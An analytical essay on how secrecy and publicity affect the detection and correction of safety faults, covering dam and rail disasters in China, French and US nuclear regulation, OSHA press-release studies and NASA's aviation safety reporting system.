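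The government kept the collapse out of the national news, and hardly anyone outside the Communist Party's leadership and a circle of water engineers knew about it until Human Rights Watch's *The Three Gorges Dam in China* (1995) publicised it abroad. That report gave the government's internal figure of 86,000 deaths and an estimate of 230,000 by eight senior Chinese critics of the Three Gorges project. The current official figure is 26,000, which covers deaths in the flood itself but not those from hunger and disease afterwards. The South China Morning Post's *Gorges disaster warning* (1995) slightly overstated the secrecy when it claimed that Beijing had never acknowledged the collapse, since the water ministry had released a figure of about 85,000 in 1989 and later withdrawn it. The records did not begin to open until 2005.

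Chinese engineers learned from the 1975 Banqiao dam disaster despite the secrecy around it. They revised their methods of estimating extreme floods, which they could do without telling the public. Repairing old dams took longer. The central government eventually acknowledged that more than 40,000 were at risk and set aside 62 billion yuan for repairs, but local governments were often unwilling or unable to add to it. People living below a weak dam had little reason to demand repairs if they had never heard of Banqiao.

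The silence also affected the debate over the much larger Three Gorges Dam. In February 1989 the journalist Dai Qing published a book of essays by the dam's critics, which helped persuade the government to postpone the project for five years. After the Tiananmen Square massacre that June, the authorities banned the book and imprisoned her for ten months. When China's parliament approved the dam in 1992, almost a third of the delegates abstained or voted against it, but the sound system was off when one opponent stood up to speak. These events show that the government could respond to informed criticism and could also quickly stop doing so. The dam has not failed, so the suppression of its critics does not prove that it had a dangerous fault.

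Teton Dam, in Idaho, collapsed in June 1976, ten months after Banqiao, killing 11 people. Its reservoir was filling for the first time. An independent panel published its findings that December, and the government later developed national guidelines for dam safety. The American system was much more open than China's after the failure, but it had not prevented the collapse.

In Italy, a free press warned of the Vajont disaster. The journalist Tina Merlin reported villagers' fears that the mountainside above the reservoir would slide into it. The authorities prosecuted her for spreading false news. A court acquitted her in 1960, but the electricity company kept filling the reservoir. In October 1963 the mountainside fell in and sent a wave over the dam, killing about 2,000 people.

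### The train collision at Wenzhou

On 23 July 2011 a high-speed train ran into the back of another on a viaduct near Wenzhou, in eastern China, killing 40 people. Lightning had damaged the signalling equipment. Railway signals should turn red when they fail, but a design flaw let this equipment keep showing an occupied stretch of track as clear. This was an engineering fault in the ordinary sense and killed people directly, unlike the false pollution readings.

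Passengers described the crash online almost at once. Other users shared pictures of excavators burying part of a train, which looked like an attempt to hide evidence. Rescuers found a two-year-old girl alive in the wreckage after officials had said there were no more survivors. The New York Times reported that China's two main microblog services carried 26 million messages about the accident within days. Propaganda officials ordered newspapers to keep to the official account, but several papers ignored the order for a while.

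Five days after the crash, a railway official publicly blamed the design of the signals, and Premier Wen Jiabao visited the site and promised an open investigation. The government published the results in December, after missing its own September deadline. Investigators found serious flaws in the equipment's design and lax checks by the railway ministry, which had approved it. They held 54 officials responsible. By then the government had cut train speeds and suspended approval of new lines. It abolished the ministry in 2013.

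Only the investigators had the equipment and design records needed to find the faulty signal at Wenzhou, but public anger probably made it harder to conduct the inquiry quietly. The order of events is consistent with the idea that dictatorships use public complaints to discipline their own officials. In a separate field experiment, Chinese regulators also responded to public appeals about polluting companies. An alternative explanation for the openness at Wenzhou is that the leadership had less reason to protect the railway ministry because it had dismissed the minister for corruption five months before the crash.

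A very similar fault had killed nine people in Washington, D.C., in June 2009, when a track circuit on the city's Metro failed to detect a stationary train and the next train ran into it. The National Transportation Safety Board, the independent US accident investigator, found that there had been a clear precursor. In 2005 the signal system had failed to detect a train near Rosslyn station, and drivers had narrowly avoided a collision. Engineers then devised a better test for the circuits, but the Metro did not add it to routine maintenance.

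The Washington investigation took 13 months and the Chinese one about five, so the more open country was slower but more predictable. The Safety Board publishes its findings whether or not the public is angry, and it issued urgent warnings about the circuits within weeks. In China, publication depended on the accident attracting enough attention without embarrassing anyone too powerful.

### French openness and the forge at Le Creusot

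Democracies differ widely in how much they require nuclear companies to disclose, and France now requires more than most. It had a poor reputation for openness after 1986, when officials played down the fallout from Chernobyl. A law of June 2006 made the nuclear safety authority (ASN) independent. It also gave anyone the right to ask a nuclear operator directly for information about radiation risks and safety measures, whereas most freedom-of-information laws apply only to public authorities.

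The 2006 law also strengthened the local information commissions, which France had begun setting up near its nuclear sites in 1981. Their members include local politicians, environmental groups, trade unionists and independent experts. They can question the operator and pay for their own studies. ASN publishes the letters it sends to operators after inspections, so a commission can see what inspectors found at its local plant.

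Tests for a new French reactor at Flamanville led to the discovery of false records at Le Creusot, a forge in Burgundy that made heavy steel parts for reactors. The tests found that the steel in parts of the reactor's pressure vessel contained too much carbon, which could make it less resistant to cracking. ASN, the French nuclear safety regulator, announced the problem in April 2015 and pressed Areva, which owned the forge, to review the forge's past work. In 2016 Areva reported irregularities in the records of about 400 parts made since 1965, about 50 of them in French reactors then in operation. Workers had marked some of the files to show that they contained results the customer was not meant to see.

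The faults had gone unnoticed for up to half a century. A local commission could ask about the reactor in its district, but it had no access to the forge's private files and no reason to suspect a steel part whose certificate looked correct. ASN had relied on those certificates too. Radio France reported in 2017 that ASN had been complaining about quality at the forge since 2005, ten years before the falsification came out. Public disclosure is of little use when the records are false, and in this case only a physical test raised the alarm.

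Once the problem was known, ASN acted firmly and publicly. It withdrew approval for a steam generator at Fessenheim, which kept that reactor closed for well over a year. In October 2016 it ordered the operator, Électricité de France (EDF), to shut five more reactors within three months so that inspectors could check the carbon content of their steam generators. In 2018, after public disclosure had failed to reveal the fraud, ASN added a protected channel through which workers could report suspected fraud.

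EDF itself found the next serious fault in October 2021, when ultrasonic tests at its Civaux plant revealed cracks in pipes that would carry emergency cooling water to the core. The tests were part of an inspection that French reactors undergo every ten years. EDF shut down four of its largest reactors and reviewed the records of earlier tests at other plants. Its inspectors later found a crack 23 millimetres deep in a 27-millimetre-thick pipe wall at the Penly plant.

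The repairs came when gas was scarce because of Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and in 2022 French nuclear output fell to its lowest level in more than 30 years. EDF still closed the reactors, unlike FirstEnergy, which had delayed an inspection at Davis-Besse to avoid an early shutdown. ASN's independence may have helped, but so did a regular inspection programme and the similarity of French reactors. EDF runs all of them and built them in a few standard designs, so a crack in one was an obvious reason to check the others.

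France changed the system again in January 2025, when it merged ASN with the separate institute that had provided its technical advice. Supporters expected quicker decisions, but opponents, including many of the institute's staff, feared that the public would no longer be able to see when the experts and the regulator disagreed.

### The order to reform the US nuclear regulator

In May 2025 President Donald Trump ordered the NRC to rewrite its rules and speed up its decisions. The order gave the agency at most 18 months to decide whether to license a new reactor, and until November 2026 to issue the final rules. It required the agency to reconsider the assumption that even very small doses of radiation carry some risk. It also called for simpler public hearings and a smaller role for the NRC's outside advisory committee.

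Like critics of the anti-nuclear campaigns, supporters of the order argue that blocking reactors leads to more deaths from air pollution. According to the order's preamble, companies completed 133 reactors that the United States approved between 1954 and 1978, but only two approved since then had begun commercial operation. Supporters also think the NRC spends too much effort on minor questions, which leaves less for serious ones. Early results suggest the agency can work faster. In December 2025, its staff finished their safety review of a new type of reactor in Wyoming after about 18 months, instead of the planned 27.

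The criticism is mainly about independence. Trump dismissed one of the NRC's five commissioners, Christopher Hanson, in June 2025 without giving a public reason. An earlier order had placed the agency's rules under White House review. Allison Macfarlane, a former head of the NRC, objected to that order in *Trump just assaulted the independence of the nuclear regulator. What could go wrong?* (2025), citing Fukushima as a warning. The NRC has also lost experienced staff. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that nearly 200 people had left since January.

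NPR reported in January 2026 that the Department of Energy had rewritten its safety rules for a programme of experimental reactors, removing hundreds of pages, and had shown the new rules to the companies involved but not to the public. Outside engineers therefore could not object to the changes.

The NRC could meet an 18-month deadline and still publish its reasoning. Shorter hearings would not always make detection much worse, since years of hearings at Diablo Canyon did not uncover the mistake in the drawings. A weaker advisory committee is more worrying, because its members have the technical knowledge to find such mistakes. A deadline may also discourage staff from raising a difficult question late in a review. It is too early to know whether any of this has affected safety, because few of the new reactors are running and a weakness that the NRC missed in 2026 might not become apparent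 for decades.

### Why counting nuclear events does not settle the matter

One way to compare political systems is to count their nuclear accidents. In *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2015) compiled one of the largest datasets of these accidents, covering 174 events at nuclear facilities between 1946 and 2014 that killed someone or did at least $50,000 of damage. Because smaller events often go unreported, they based most of their analysis on those that cost more than $20 million. They estimated that by 2014 the rate of these larger events was 0.002 to 0.003 per reactor per year, and that it varied between regions by as much as a factor of three.

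That variation may reflect differences in reporting rather than safety, because the researchers collected their events from sources in English. An accident in the United States was much more likely to appear in an English-language newspaper or court filing than one in the Soviet Union, where even reactor operators did not hear about accidents at similar plants. Wheatley and colleagues suggest that the typical recorded event became much smaller after 1979 partly because the industry had begun to report more small events.

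The damage measure also makes strict countries look worse because it includes fines, legal claims and lost production along with physical damage. When a regulator closes a reactor for two years to replace a corroded lid, the event becomes very expensive. If another country quietly patches the same kind of lid and restarts the reactor, the event may never enter the data.

The official alternative is the International Nuclear Event Scale, which rates events from 0 to 7. Only 72 of the 174 events had a rating, and the IAEA did not publish a full historical list. The ratings were also inconsistent with the damage. Fukushima would have needed a rating of 10 or 11 to match its cost.

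Even with perfect reporting, there would be too few serious accidents to compare countries. A country with 50 reactors accumulates 1,000 reactor-years in 20 years. At a rate of 0.0025 per reactor-year, it would average 2.5 events costing more than $20 million over that period. It would have about an 11 percent probability of recording at least five by chance, and five is the average for a country twice as dangerous. If the more dangerous country also hides half of its events, the two countries will on average record the same number.

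The costs are even less reliable than the counts, because a few disasters dominate them. For events after 1980, the chance that an event in this group costs more than x million dollars is roughly:

(20 ÷ x)^0.55

About 28 percent of these events should therefore cost more than $200 million, and 28 percent of those should cost more than $2 billion. Fukushima alone accounted for nearly 60 percent of the damage from all 174 events. That accident would have completely changed a ranking of countries by cost in one afternoon in March 2011, although the plant's weakness had existed for decades.

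There is no independent check on what each country reports about faults in its reactors. Economists could check China's air monitors against satellite data, but satellites cannot detect cracks in a reactor's pipes.

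## Statistical studies and experiments on publicity

Serious accidents are rare, so economists have studied the effects of publicity on more common events, such as workplace violations, injuries and illegal emissions. Their studies mostly concern breaches of known rules, such as a missing guardrail, rather than undiscovered design flaws.

### Deterrence by reputation

A company that breaks a safety rule risks a fine, but only if an inspector comes. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which enforces US workplace safety rules, and its state counterparts inspected fewer than one percent of the 8 million workplaces they covered in 2016. If a violation is publicized, workers may also leave or demand more pay, and customers may go elsewhere. Deterrence by reputation means that managers obey the rules to avoid these losses.

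Let C be the yearly cost of obeying a rule, p the yearly chance of being caught breaking it, F the fine and L the loss from bad publicity. A manager who cares only about money will obey when:

C < p × (F + L)

To use invented numbers, suppose a company that violates a safety rule has a 1% chance each year of being caught and fined $40,000. The expected fine is $400 a year, so a safety guard that costs $1,000 a year costs more than it saves. If bad publicity would cost the company another $200,000, the expected loss rises to $2,400 a year and the guard pays for itself. But publicity also gives the manager more reason to hide the violation, which would lower the chance of being caught.

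A simple correlation can't show which response is more common. Regulators and newspapers usually publicise the worst offenders, so companies in the news would look dangerous even if the publicity made them safer. Following the same companies over time can make publicity look more effective than it is, because companies often improve after an unusually bad year anyway. After a disaster, press attention, new laws and extra inspections tend to arrive together, so their effects are hard to separate. Researchers therefore need to compare workplaces that were alike until some of them got publicity.

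### OSHA's press releases

In May 2009 OSHA told its regional offices to issue a press release whenever an inspection led to fines of at least $40,000, or $45,000 in some regions. The releases named the employer, described the violations and went to local newspapers and trade publications. A few regions already did this. In April 2009, for example, OSHA fined a poultry plant in Gainesville, Georgia, $73,275 for violations that included missing guardrails and flexible cords used in place of fixed wiring. The local newspaper ran the story the same day.

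In *Regulation by Shaming*, Johnson (2020) used the press-release cutoff as a substitute for an experiment. A workplace fined $41,000 was probably no more dangerous than one fined $39,000, but was much more likely to get a press release. This comparison, called a regression discontinuity design, would fail if employers could bargain their fines down to just below the cutoff, much as Chinese officials kept reported deaths just under their ceilings. But OSHA had not made the cutoff public, and in a 2017 draft Johnson found no unusual cluster of fines below it. Workplaces on either side also had similar records of past inspections and violations.

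Johnson mainly studied workplaces in the same industry as a fined workplace and within 5 kilometres of it. Their managers and workers were the most likely to see the news. He counted the violations that inspectors found at these workplaces over the next three years.

OSHA's offices did not apply the rule strictly, so crossing the cutoff raised the chance of a press release by only 24 percentage points. The published appendix to Johnson's study shows that inspectors found 0.40 fewer violations per inspection near workplaces just above the cutoff. If press releases caused the whole difference, the effect of each release was:

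0.40 ÷ 0.24 ≈ 1.7 fewer violations

Neighbours of workplaces just below the cutoff averaged 2.3 violations, so this is a fall of about 73 percent. The estimate is imprecise. Its standard error implies a range from about 0.4 to 2.9 fewer violations, the top of which exceeds the 2.3 average. The evidence that press releases reduced violations is therefore much stronger than the evidence for any particular percentage. Within 50 kilometres, the average reduction was smaller, about 30 percent. The 2017 draft found no effect on workplaces in other industries.

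Johnson's most quoted result is that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to achieve as much as one press release. Safety+Health's *'Regulation by Shaming'* gives the main inputs. In the three years after a typical release, OSHA carried out about 311 inspections in the same industry within 50 kilometres, and violations were about 30 percent lower. An earlier study had found that one inspection reduces later violations at the same workplace by 48 percent. The calculation is roughly:

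311 × 0.30 ÷ 0.48 ≈ 194

Rounding may explain why this is slightly below 210. Johnson's 2017 draft gave at least 40, because it counted only the 20 or so inspections within 5 kilometres. The number grew mainly because he included a larger area, not because he found a larger effect. The comparison also ignores any effect an ordinary inspection has on the neighbours, who may hear about it without a press release. A regulator can't replace inspections with press releases, since each release reports what an inspector found.

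### Violations that come to light only when an inspector visits

Johnson could count violations only at workplaces that OSHA inspected, and a press release might change which workplaces it inspected. Suppose an area has one plant with ten violations and another with two. An accident at the first plant brings an inspector, who also visits the second on a routine tour, and the average is six violations per inspected plant. Now suppose a press release frightens the first plant's manager into fixing the one hazard that would have caused the accident. The inspector visits only the second plant, and the average is two. The measured average is two-thirds lower, although only one of the twelve violations has been fixed.

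To address this, Johnson looked separately at inspections that OSHA had planned in advance, usually as part of a campaign covering a whole industry or region. Accidents and complaints did not influence these visits. In the 2017 draft, violations near workplaces above the cutoff fell by 0.65 per planned inspection, compared with 0.63 for all inspections. In the published study, fines fell by about 43 percent in planned inspections and 45 percent in all inspections, though the estimate for planned inspections was less certain.

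A workplace can comply with more rules without becoming much less dangerous, so he also checked whether people were safer. OSHA inspects after a death or an accident that puts three or more workers in hospital. In the draft, he found 47 percent fewer of these inspections near workplaces above the cutoff. That is implausibly large, because crossing the cutoff raised the chance of a press release by 25 to 30 percentage points in the draft's data, so each release would have had to prevent more accidents than normally happened. Serious accidents were so rare in these small areas that chance could have exaggerated the effect. The result is some evidence that accidents fell, but not a reliable estimate of how much.

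### Why neighbouring employers improved

Employers might have complied because they feared bad publicity, or because the news reminded them that OSHA could fine them. Johnson reasoned that if managers were learning which rules OSHA cared about, they would mainly fix the kinds of violations described in the press release. In the published appendix, violations of the publicised rules and of all other rules each fell by 0.22 per inspection. Violations of the publicised rules had been less common, so they fell by about 25 percent, compared with about 15 percent for the others, and some managers may well have been learning about enforcement.

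The evidence about labour unions is more persuasive. Where unions were relatively common, a press release led to about 1.8 fewer violations per inspection at workplaces within 10 kilometres, but it had practically no effect where they were less common. Johnson found a similar contrast between states with and without "right-to-work" laws, which weaken unions by letting workers refuse to pay dues. Both findings fit his explanation that employers improved conditions to avoid demands from their workers. Areas with strong unions also differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't prove that unions were the cause.

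The effect on the publicised workplaces themselves is less clear. They had fewer violations afterwards when Johnson counted all inspections, but when he excluded inspections prompted by complaints, referrals or accidents, the difference could easily have been due to chance. In an early draft, Johnson (2014), estimates of this effect were mostly statistically insignificant and changed with the range of fines included.

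Edwin Foulke, who ran OSHA before the 2009 policy, told Safety+Health that too many things affect safety for anyone to credit a press release with an improvement. The comparison at the cutoff largely answers that objection. He also doubted that the effect would last, but Johnson still found fewer violations in the third year. His stronger objection was that an employer with 100 minor violations and a $5,000 fine would fall below the cutoff and get no publicity, even if it had a worse overall attitude to safety than an employer with one serious violation. The Trump administration ended the policy in 2017, according to Insurance Journal's *How Shaming Works to Improve Workplace Safety* (2020).

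### More tips from workers

Press releases may also help OSHA find violations. Heese and Leonelli (2025), in *The Effects of Regulators' Press Releases on Employee Whistleblowing*, used the same cutoff to study tips from workers, which prompt about 22 percent of OSHA's inspections. They obtained records of more than a million tips and examined 554 press releases issued between 2003 and 2023. They compared counties where OSHA had issued a press release about a workplace with counties in the same state where a fine had fallen below the cutoff.

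After a press release about a violation, workers in the same industry sent OSHA about 15 percent more tips. The increase came mainly after releases that mentioned OSHA's whistleblower programme and those that newspapers covered. It was concentrated in states with strong unions and in counties far from an OSHA office. Workers sent more tips about the kind of violation publicised, but not about unrelated ones. This suggests they had learned what counted as a violation or had become more confident that OSHA would respond.

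The total effect was modest. Heese and Leonelli estimate that the 554 releases produced about 400 extra tips, 172 extra inspections and 845 extra recorded violations. That is less than one extra tip per release, and the effect disappeared after about six months. They also claim that the releases prevented 144 injuries, but their published calculation gives that number only if injuries fell by 48 percent, and they report a fall of 0.48 percent.

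Heese and Leonelli found that recorded violations rose after a press release, while Johnson found that they fell. Tips lead inspectors to workplaces with problems, so more tips can raise the number of recorded violations even while other employers comply better. OSHA's violation total is therefore as hard to interpret as any other incident count.

### Mine-safety records that were already public

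A US law on mine safety made it possible to study the effect of publishing information separately from the effect of getting people to notice it. In April 2010, an explosion at the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. Congress responded by adding a mine-safety section to the Dodd-Frank Act, a law about financial regulation. The section required companies registered with the US financial regulator to include their mines' serious safety violations in their financial reports. They also had to announce, within four business days, any imminent danger order, which an inspector issues when miners face immediate danger.

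The mine-safety regulator had posted this information on its website since 2000, usually within a day of an inspection. Few people visited the site, and it was not easy to work out a company's overall record from it. The new law put the same information in documents that investors were much more likely to read.

*The Real Effects of Mandatory Dissemination of Non-Financial Information through Financial Reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2016) compared changes after the law at mines whose owners had to make these disclosures with changes at mines whose owners did not. Violations per inspection hour fell by 11 percent more at the mines covered by the law, and injuries fell by 13 percent more. Those mines also became less productive, which raised labour costs by about 0.9 percent of revenue. The lost productivity makes the safety improvement more believable, because better paperwork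 alone would not have slowed production much.

The main concern is that public anger about Upper Big Branch may have affected large, well-known companies more than small private ones. Christensen and colleagues found no difference between the two groups' trends in the ten years before the law. The groups also responded similarly to a 2006 law that was passed after earlier mining deaths but applied to every mine. These findings make the problem less likely but don't rule it out, since the 2010 disaster may have caused a different kind of anger.

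The study also checked whether inspectors had helped companies by classing serious violations as minor ones, which did not have to appear in financial reports. The number of minor violations did not increase, as it would have if inspectors had done this. Mine operators report injuries to the regulator themselves, so some companies might have underreported them. But the new disclosures were mostly about violations, so companies had less reason to hide an ordinary injury.

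A company's shares fell by 0.41 percent on average after it announced an imminent danger order, and mutual funds reduced their holdings, especially funds that promised socially responsible investment. Investors reacted more strongly than when the same kind of order appeared only on the regulator's website. At least some of the pressure here came from shareholders, whereas at the workplaces OSHA oversees it seems to have come mostly from workers.

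### Public and private complaints in China

*Does the Squeaky Wheel Get More Grease?* (Buntaine, Greenstone and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which volunteers in China complained about companies that had broken pollution standards. The researchers randomly chose which companies the volunteers would complain about. Some complaints went to the regulator publicly, through social media, and others went privately. Because the companies were assigned at random, differences between the groups were unlikely to come from how much they had polluted at the start.

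Public complaints substantially reduced violations and emissions, while private ones had a smaller effect. According to Stanford SCCEI's *Does Citizen Participation Affect Environmental Governance in China?*, extra "likes" and "shares" on public complaints made regulators 40 percent more likely to reply in writing and 65 percent more likely to investigate on site. Regulators could have acted just as firmly on private complaints, so they seem to have been responding partly to the publicity.

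Buntaine and colleagues tested whether complaints about some polluters led busy regulators to neglect others. They varied, by prefecture (a large administrative district), the share of companies that received complaints. If regulators were merely shifting their attention, companies without complaints should have polluted more where many of their neighbours had them, but the researchers found no such increase.

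Their explanation is that public complaints made local officials worry more about unrest and less about economic growth. That motive may be weaker where officials fear protests less. 2035 Initiative's *Public participation in governance strengthens pollution enforcement* also points out that the volunteers used government-approved channels. A campaign that the authorities considered hostile might have ended differently.

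### Estimating what nuclear inspectors miss

The studies of American workplaces and mines count only the violations that inspectors recorded. Feinstein's models of US nuclear inspections compare inspectors to estimate how many violations went unrecorded. If one inspector regularly records fewer violations than another at similar plants, the most likely reason is that he misses more of them. Inspectors differ in how much they find partly because the work requires judgement. GAO noted in 2013 that NRC staff had to decide for themselves whether a concern amounted to a violation and how serious it was.

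Suppose a strict inspector and a lenient one each make 100 randomly assigned inspections. The strict inspector records 60 violations and the lenient one 30. The plants they visited should have had about the same number of violations, so the lenient inspector probably catches half as many as the strict one. But we can't tell from this comparison how many violations the strict inspector missed.

| Share of violations the strict inspector catches | Share the lenient inspector catches | Actual violations in all 200 inspections | Missed violations |
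|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | 120 | 30 |
| 80% | 40% | 150 | 60 |
| 50% | 25% | 240 | 150 |

All of these possibilities fit the 90 recorded violations equally well, so the analyst has to add an assumption, such as that the best inspectors miss nothing. Real inspectors also don't visit plants at random. Feinstein's models therefore accounted for differences between plants and for violations that might last from one inspection to the next. He also used the models to study whether undetected violations were related to abnormal occurrences at the plants.

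The US tax agency later adopted the method to estimate how much income its auditors fail to find. GAO reported that the adjustment nearly doubled one estimate of unpaid tax, from $145 billion to $278 billion, and that the agency had not analysed why so much went undetected. The Tax Policy Center's *The Tax Gap's Many Shades of Gray* adds that the method uses the auditors who recommend the largest increases as the standard for all the others. Some of those recommendations are wrong. In ordinary audits from 2015 to 2019, only 63 percent of the extra tax that auditors recommended survived appeals and other reductions. A strict nuclear inspector may likewise record some violations that did not occur.

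The method also can't detect a fault that every inspector misses. For example, comparing inspectors' records before Three Mile Island would not have revealed any trouble with the relief valve, because the NRC's categories excluded it from close inspection.

### From known violations to unknown faults

These studies provide good evidence that publicity makes people more likely to correct faults they know about. Heese and Leonelli's results suggest that it can also make workers more likely to report faults. None of the studies measured whether publicity helps anyone notice design faults that the rules don't mention.

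That is a serious gap for reactors. A manager who reads about a neighbour's fine can check the factory for missing guardrails, but the managers at Diablo Canyon had nothing specific to correct until the young engineer noticed the wrong drawing. Fear of publicity might have led them to pay for more checks of the calculations, which would have improved their chances of finding the mistake. It might equally have led them to spend the money on whatever inspectors and journalists were likely to look at.

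Workers may have less influence too. A union can demand a guardrail because its members can see that one is missing, but few of them could tell that a calculation overstated the strength of a pipe support. Publicity may also add less in an industry that regulators already watch closely. OSHA rarely visits any given workplace, whereas the NRC has inspectors permanently stationed at nuclear plants. Johnson left open whether publicity would work as well where inspections are frequent and fines are high.

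The publicity in these studies also followed from information that companies could not easily keep private, such as an inspector's findings, so the studies don't measure how much publicity deters companies from reporting their own faults.

A fall in ordinary injuries does not show that a disaster has become less likely. In April 2010, managers visited the Deepwater Horizon oil rig in the Gulf of Mexico partly to congratulate the crew on seven years without an injury that made anyone miss a day of work. The rig exploded on the night of the visit, and 11 people died. BP, which had hired the rig, sold less fuel at lower margins in the weeks after the oil spill. Its customers punished it, but only after they learned from the accident that something was wrong.

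## Public reports and confidential reports compared

OSHA's press releases publicised what an inspector had already found, but many near misses leave no evidence. If a pilot misreads an altitude and lands safely, nobody else may know unless the pilot reports the mistake. The main argument for confidentiality is that people will report candidly only if they trust that nobody will use their words against them. On this view, publicising reports discourages people from making them, which lawyers call a chilling effect.

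People who report a problem may fear punishment by a regulator or employer, or exposure to the press and lawyers. A reporting system can remove one fear and leave the other. American aviation and nuclear power have tried several combinations of protections since the 1970s, and their experience gives some idea of how much secrecy people need to report candidly.

### From a pilot's form to a safety alert

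In 1975, a few months after TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain that another airline's crew had narrowly missed, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) invited pilots and air traffic controllers to report hazards, but few did. The FAA also punishes pilots who break its rules, and AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program* quotes the FAA as admitting that this role would discourage people from trusting the scheme. The FAA therefore asked NASA, which has no power over pilots' licences, to receive the reports instead. NASA opened the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) in April 1976.

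Anyone can send NASA an aviation safety report, using a form with a detachable strip for their name and contact details. Under the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), NASA first checks for reports of accidents or crimes and refers them to the authorities with the senders' names still attached. Confidentiality therefore covers reports of hazards and near misses, but not accidents or crimes.

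According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, two analysts with experience as pilots, controllers or mechanics next screen each report within five working days. They may call the sender to clarify a detail. They return the strip as a receipt, delete anything that could identify a person or company, and destroy the original. They combine reports of the same event and add the most useful ones to a database that anyone can search.

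The receipt gives the sender limited immunity. Suppose the FAA learns from radar that a pilot flew at the wrong altitude. It can still record a violation, but it will not fine the pilot or suspend the licence if:

- the pilot broke the rule by mistake
- the event involved no crime, no accident and no sign that the pilot was unfit to fly
- the FAA has not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years
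- the pilot sent NASA a report within ten days.

The waiver does not bind the pilot's employer or prevent a lawsuit.

If a report describes a continuing hazard, NASA sends an anonymized alert to whoever can deal with it. After a 2023 alert about confusing markings at Los Angeles airport, officials there agreed to enlarge a painted X and move it closer to the runway. In response to another alert, the FAA found that two of its charts had conflicting information about a holding pattern (the loop that waiting aircraft fly) and promised to correct them.

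The system received about 400 reports a month in its early days and 8,841 a month in 2023. According to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), it now usually receives more than 10,000 a month and has received over 2.3 million in all.

### What volunteers report

Like other incident counts, these totals do not measure danger. AVweb's *NASA Says ASRS Record Numbers Reflect ‘Healthy Safety Culture’* says that NASA welcomed a surge of reports in 2023. When reports of rule violations fell in another voluntary scheme two years later, its organisers told AIN (2025) that employees might have stopped taking part.

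The mix of reporters also affects which faults appear. In February 2026, pilots sent 69 percent of the reports and mechanics sent 3 percent. Pilots can describe a warning light that came on for no reason, but they rarely know when a supplier has made a calculation error. NASA issued about 1,560 alerts between 2014 and 2023. Airport conditions were the most common subject, and 23 percent of the alerts concerned aircraft systems, electronics or engines. The system is therefore probably better at finding confusing procedures than hidden design flaws.

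Confidentiality made this worse at first. *The Aviation Safety Reporting System* (Eisenbraun, 1980) recounts that aviation groups agreed to support the scheme only after the FAA promised to keep the make and model of aircraft out of the database. That protected manufacturers and airlines, but it would have made a fault in one model very hard to trace. NASA later relaxed the restriction, and it recently searched for failures involving the wing slats of Boeing 737s at the FAA's request.

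Immunity also gives people a selfish reason to report. Langhorne Bond, who ran the FAA in the late 1970s, complained that one airline had given its pilots blank forms and told them to file one whenever they might have nearly broken a rule. Such reports can still be useful, but they tend to describe mistakes that the FAA might have discovered anyway. A pilot has less to gain from reporting a hazard that involved no violation.

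Staff shortages, already a problem in the early 2000s, have limited how much NASA can learn from the reports it gets. The reporting system's director said in an older InvestigateWest article that its funding had not risen since 1997.

### Does protection bring in more reports?

The FAA had already tried protected reporting in 1968, when it began collecting reports of near misses between aircraft and promised immunity to those who sent them. It withdrew the promise after about a year, and the number of reports fell so far that it abandoned the programme in 1971. When NASA took over the later scheme in 1976, the number of reports rose about tenfold.

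These are large changes, but Eisenbraun took both from congressional testimony by aviation groups that wanted to keep the immunity. The increase in 1976 also had several possible causes. NASA became the recipient of the reports, the FAA made concessions, and the groups began urging their members to take part. Immunity alone does not explain the rise, because the FAA's unsuccessful 1975 scheme had offered it too, and people seem to have cared at least as much about who would receive their reports.

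The original immunity covered everyone involved in an incident as soon as one of them reported it. In 1979 Bond proposed to end it and keep only the promise of anonymity. He said that in 1976 and 1977 the FAA had completed 324 enforcement actions against airline pilots but had dropped 116 because of the immunity. John Burton, the congressman whose subcommittee oversaw the FAA, replied that in about 28 percent of the dropped cases the FAA had missed its own 45-day deadline for asking NASA whether a report existed.

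In the resulting compromise, the FAA limited immunity to the person who sent the report and denied it to people with a previous violation. Reporting continued and later grew enormously, although critics had feared that any cut to immunity would ruin the system. Some of that growth came from more flights, electronic forms and airlines forwarding their own staff's reports. Some may also be duplication, because two pilots in the same cockpit now each need a receipt. Even so, the blanket immunity that its defenders had called critical was evidently not essential.

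Until 2001, journalists in Denmark could use freedom-of-information law to obtain air traffic controllers' incident reports. A new law then made reporting compulsory, protected people who reported from punishment and kept the reports confidential. Peter Nørbjerg, of the Danish air traffic service, wrote that controllers had filed about 15 reports in the year before the change and 980 in the year after. Most described minor events, but reports of aircraft passing too close together also roughly tripled. This is strong evidence that the law increased reporting, but the increase cannot be attributed to confidentiality alone because the law also penalised people who failed to report.

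### From reports to repairs

In the simple model of detection and correction, protected reporting raises the chance that someone reports a fault but does little to make anyone repair it. NASA has no authority to correct anything and depends on airports, manufacturers and the FAA to act on its alerts. From 2014 to 2023 it issued about one alert for every 600 reports it received. The share of separate hazards that led to an alert was higher, because several reports often describe the same hazard.

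The clearest early success began with a warning much like the one missed before the 1974 TWA crash, but this one led to a correction that protected other flights. A pilot approaching Las Vegas at night followed a controller's instructions down to 3,500 feet. He asked three times for the minimum safe altitude over the surrounding terrain before the controller told him it was 4,800 feet. NASA already had a similar report from another pilot and alerted the FAA, which changed its procedures.

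Others doubted that such successes were common. Bond said the FAA's regional directors all agreed that they had learned nothing significant from the system. Much of the data was nearly a year old, and the FAA could not check reports without names. NASA's advisory committee acknowledged in 1979 that the system had not yet significantly changed the organisations that ran American aviation. But the FAA had an interest in defending its own information, and its inspectors would not normally hear a pilot explain why a chart was confusing.

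NASA now credits the reports with contributing to larger reforms, including a 1981 rule against unnecessary conversation in the cockpit during take-off and landing. It also concedes that nobody can count the accidents the reports have prevented. There is therefore much stronger evidence that protecting people who report encourages reporting than that the reports save lives.

### Investigators who cannot punish

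Aviation also separates accident investigation from regulation. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents, and the FAA makes rules in response. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) uses this division as one of its models for AI incident-reporting law. Congress made the Safety Board fully independent in 1975, so it can criticise the FAA without the FAA's permission.

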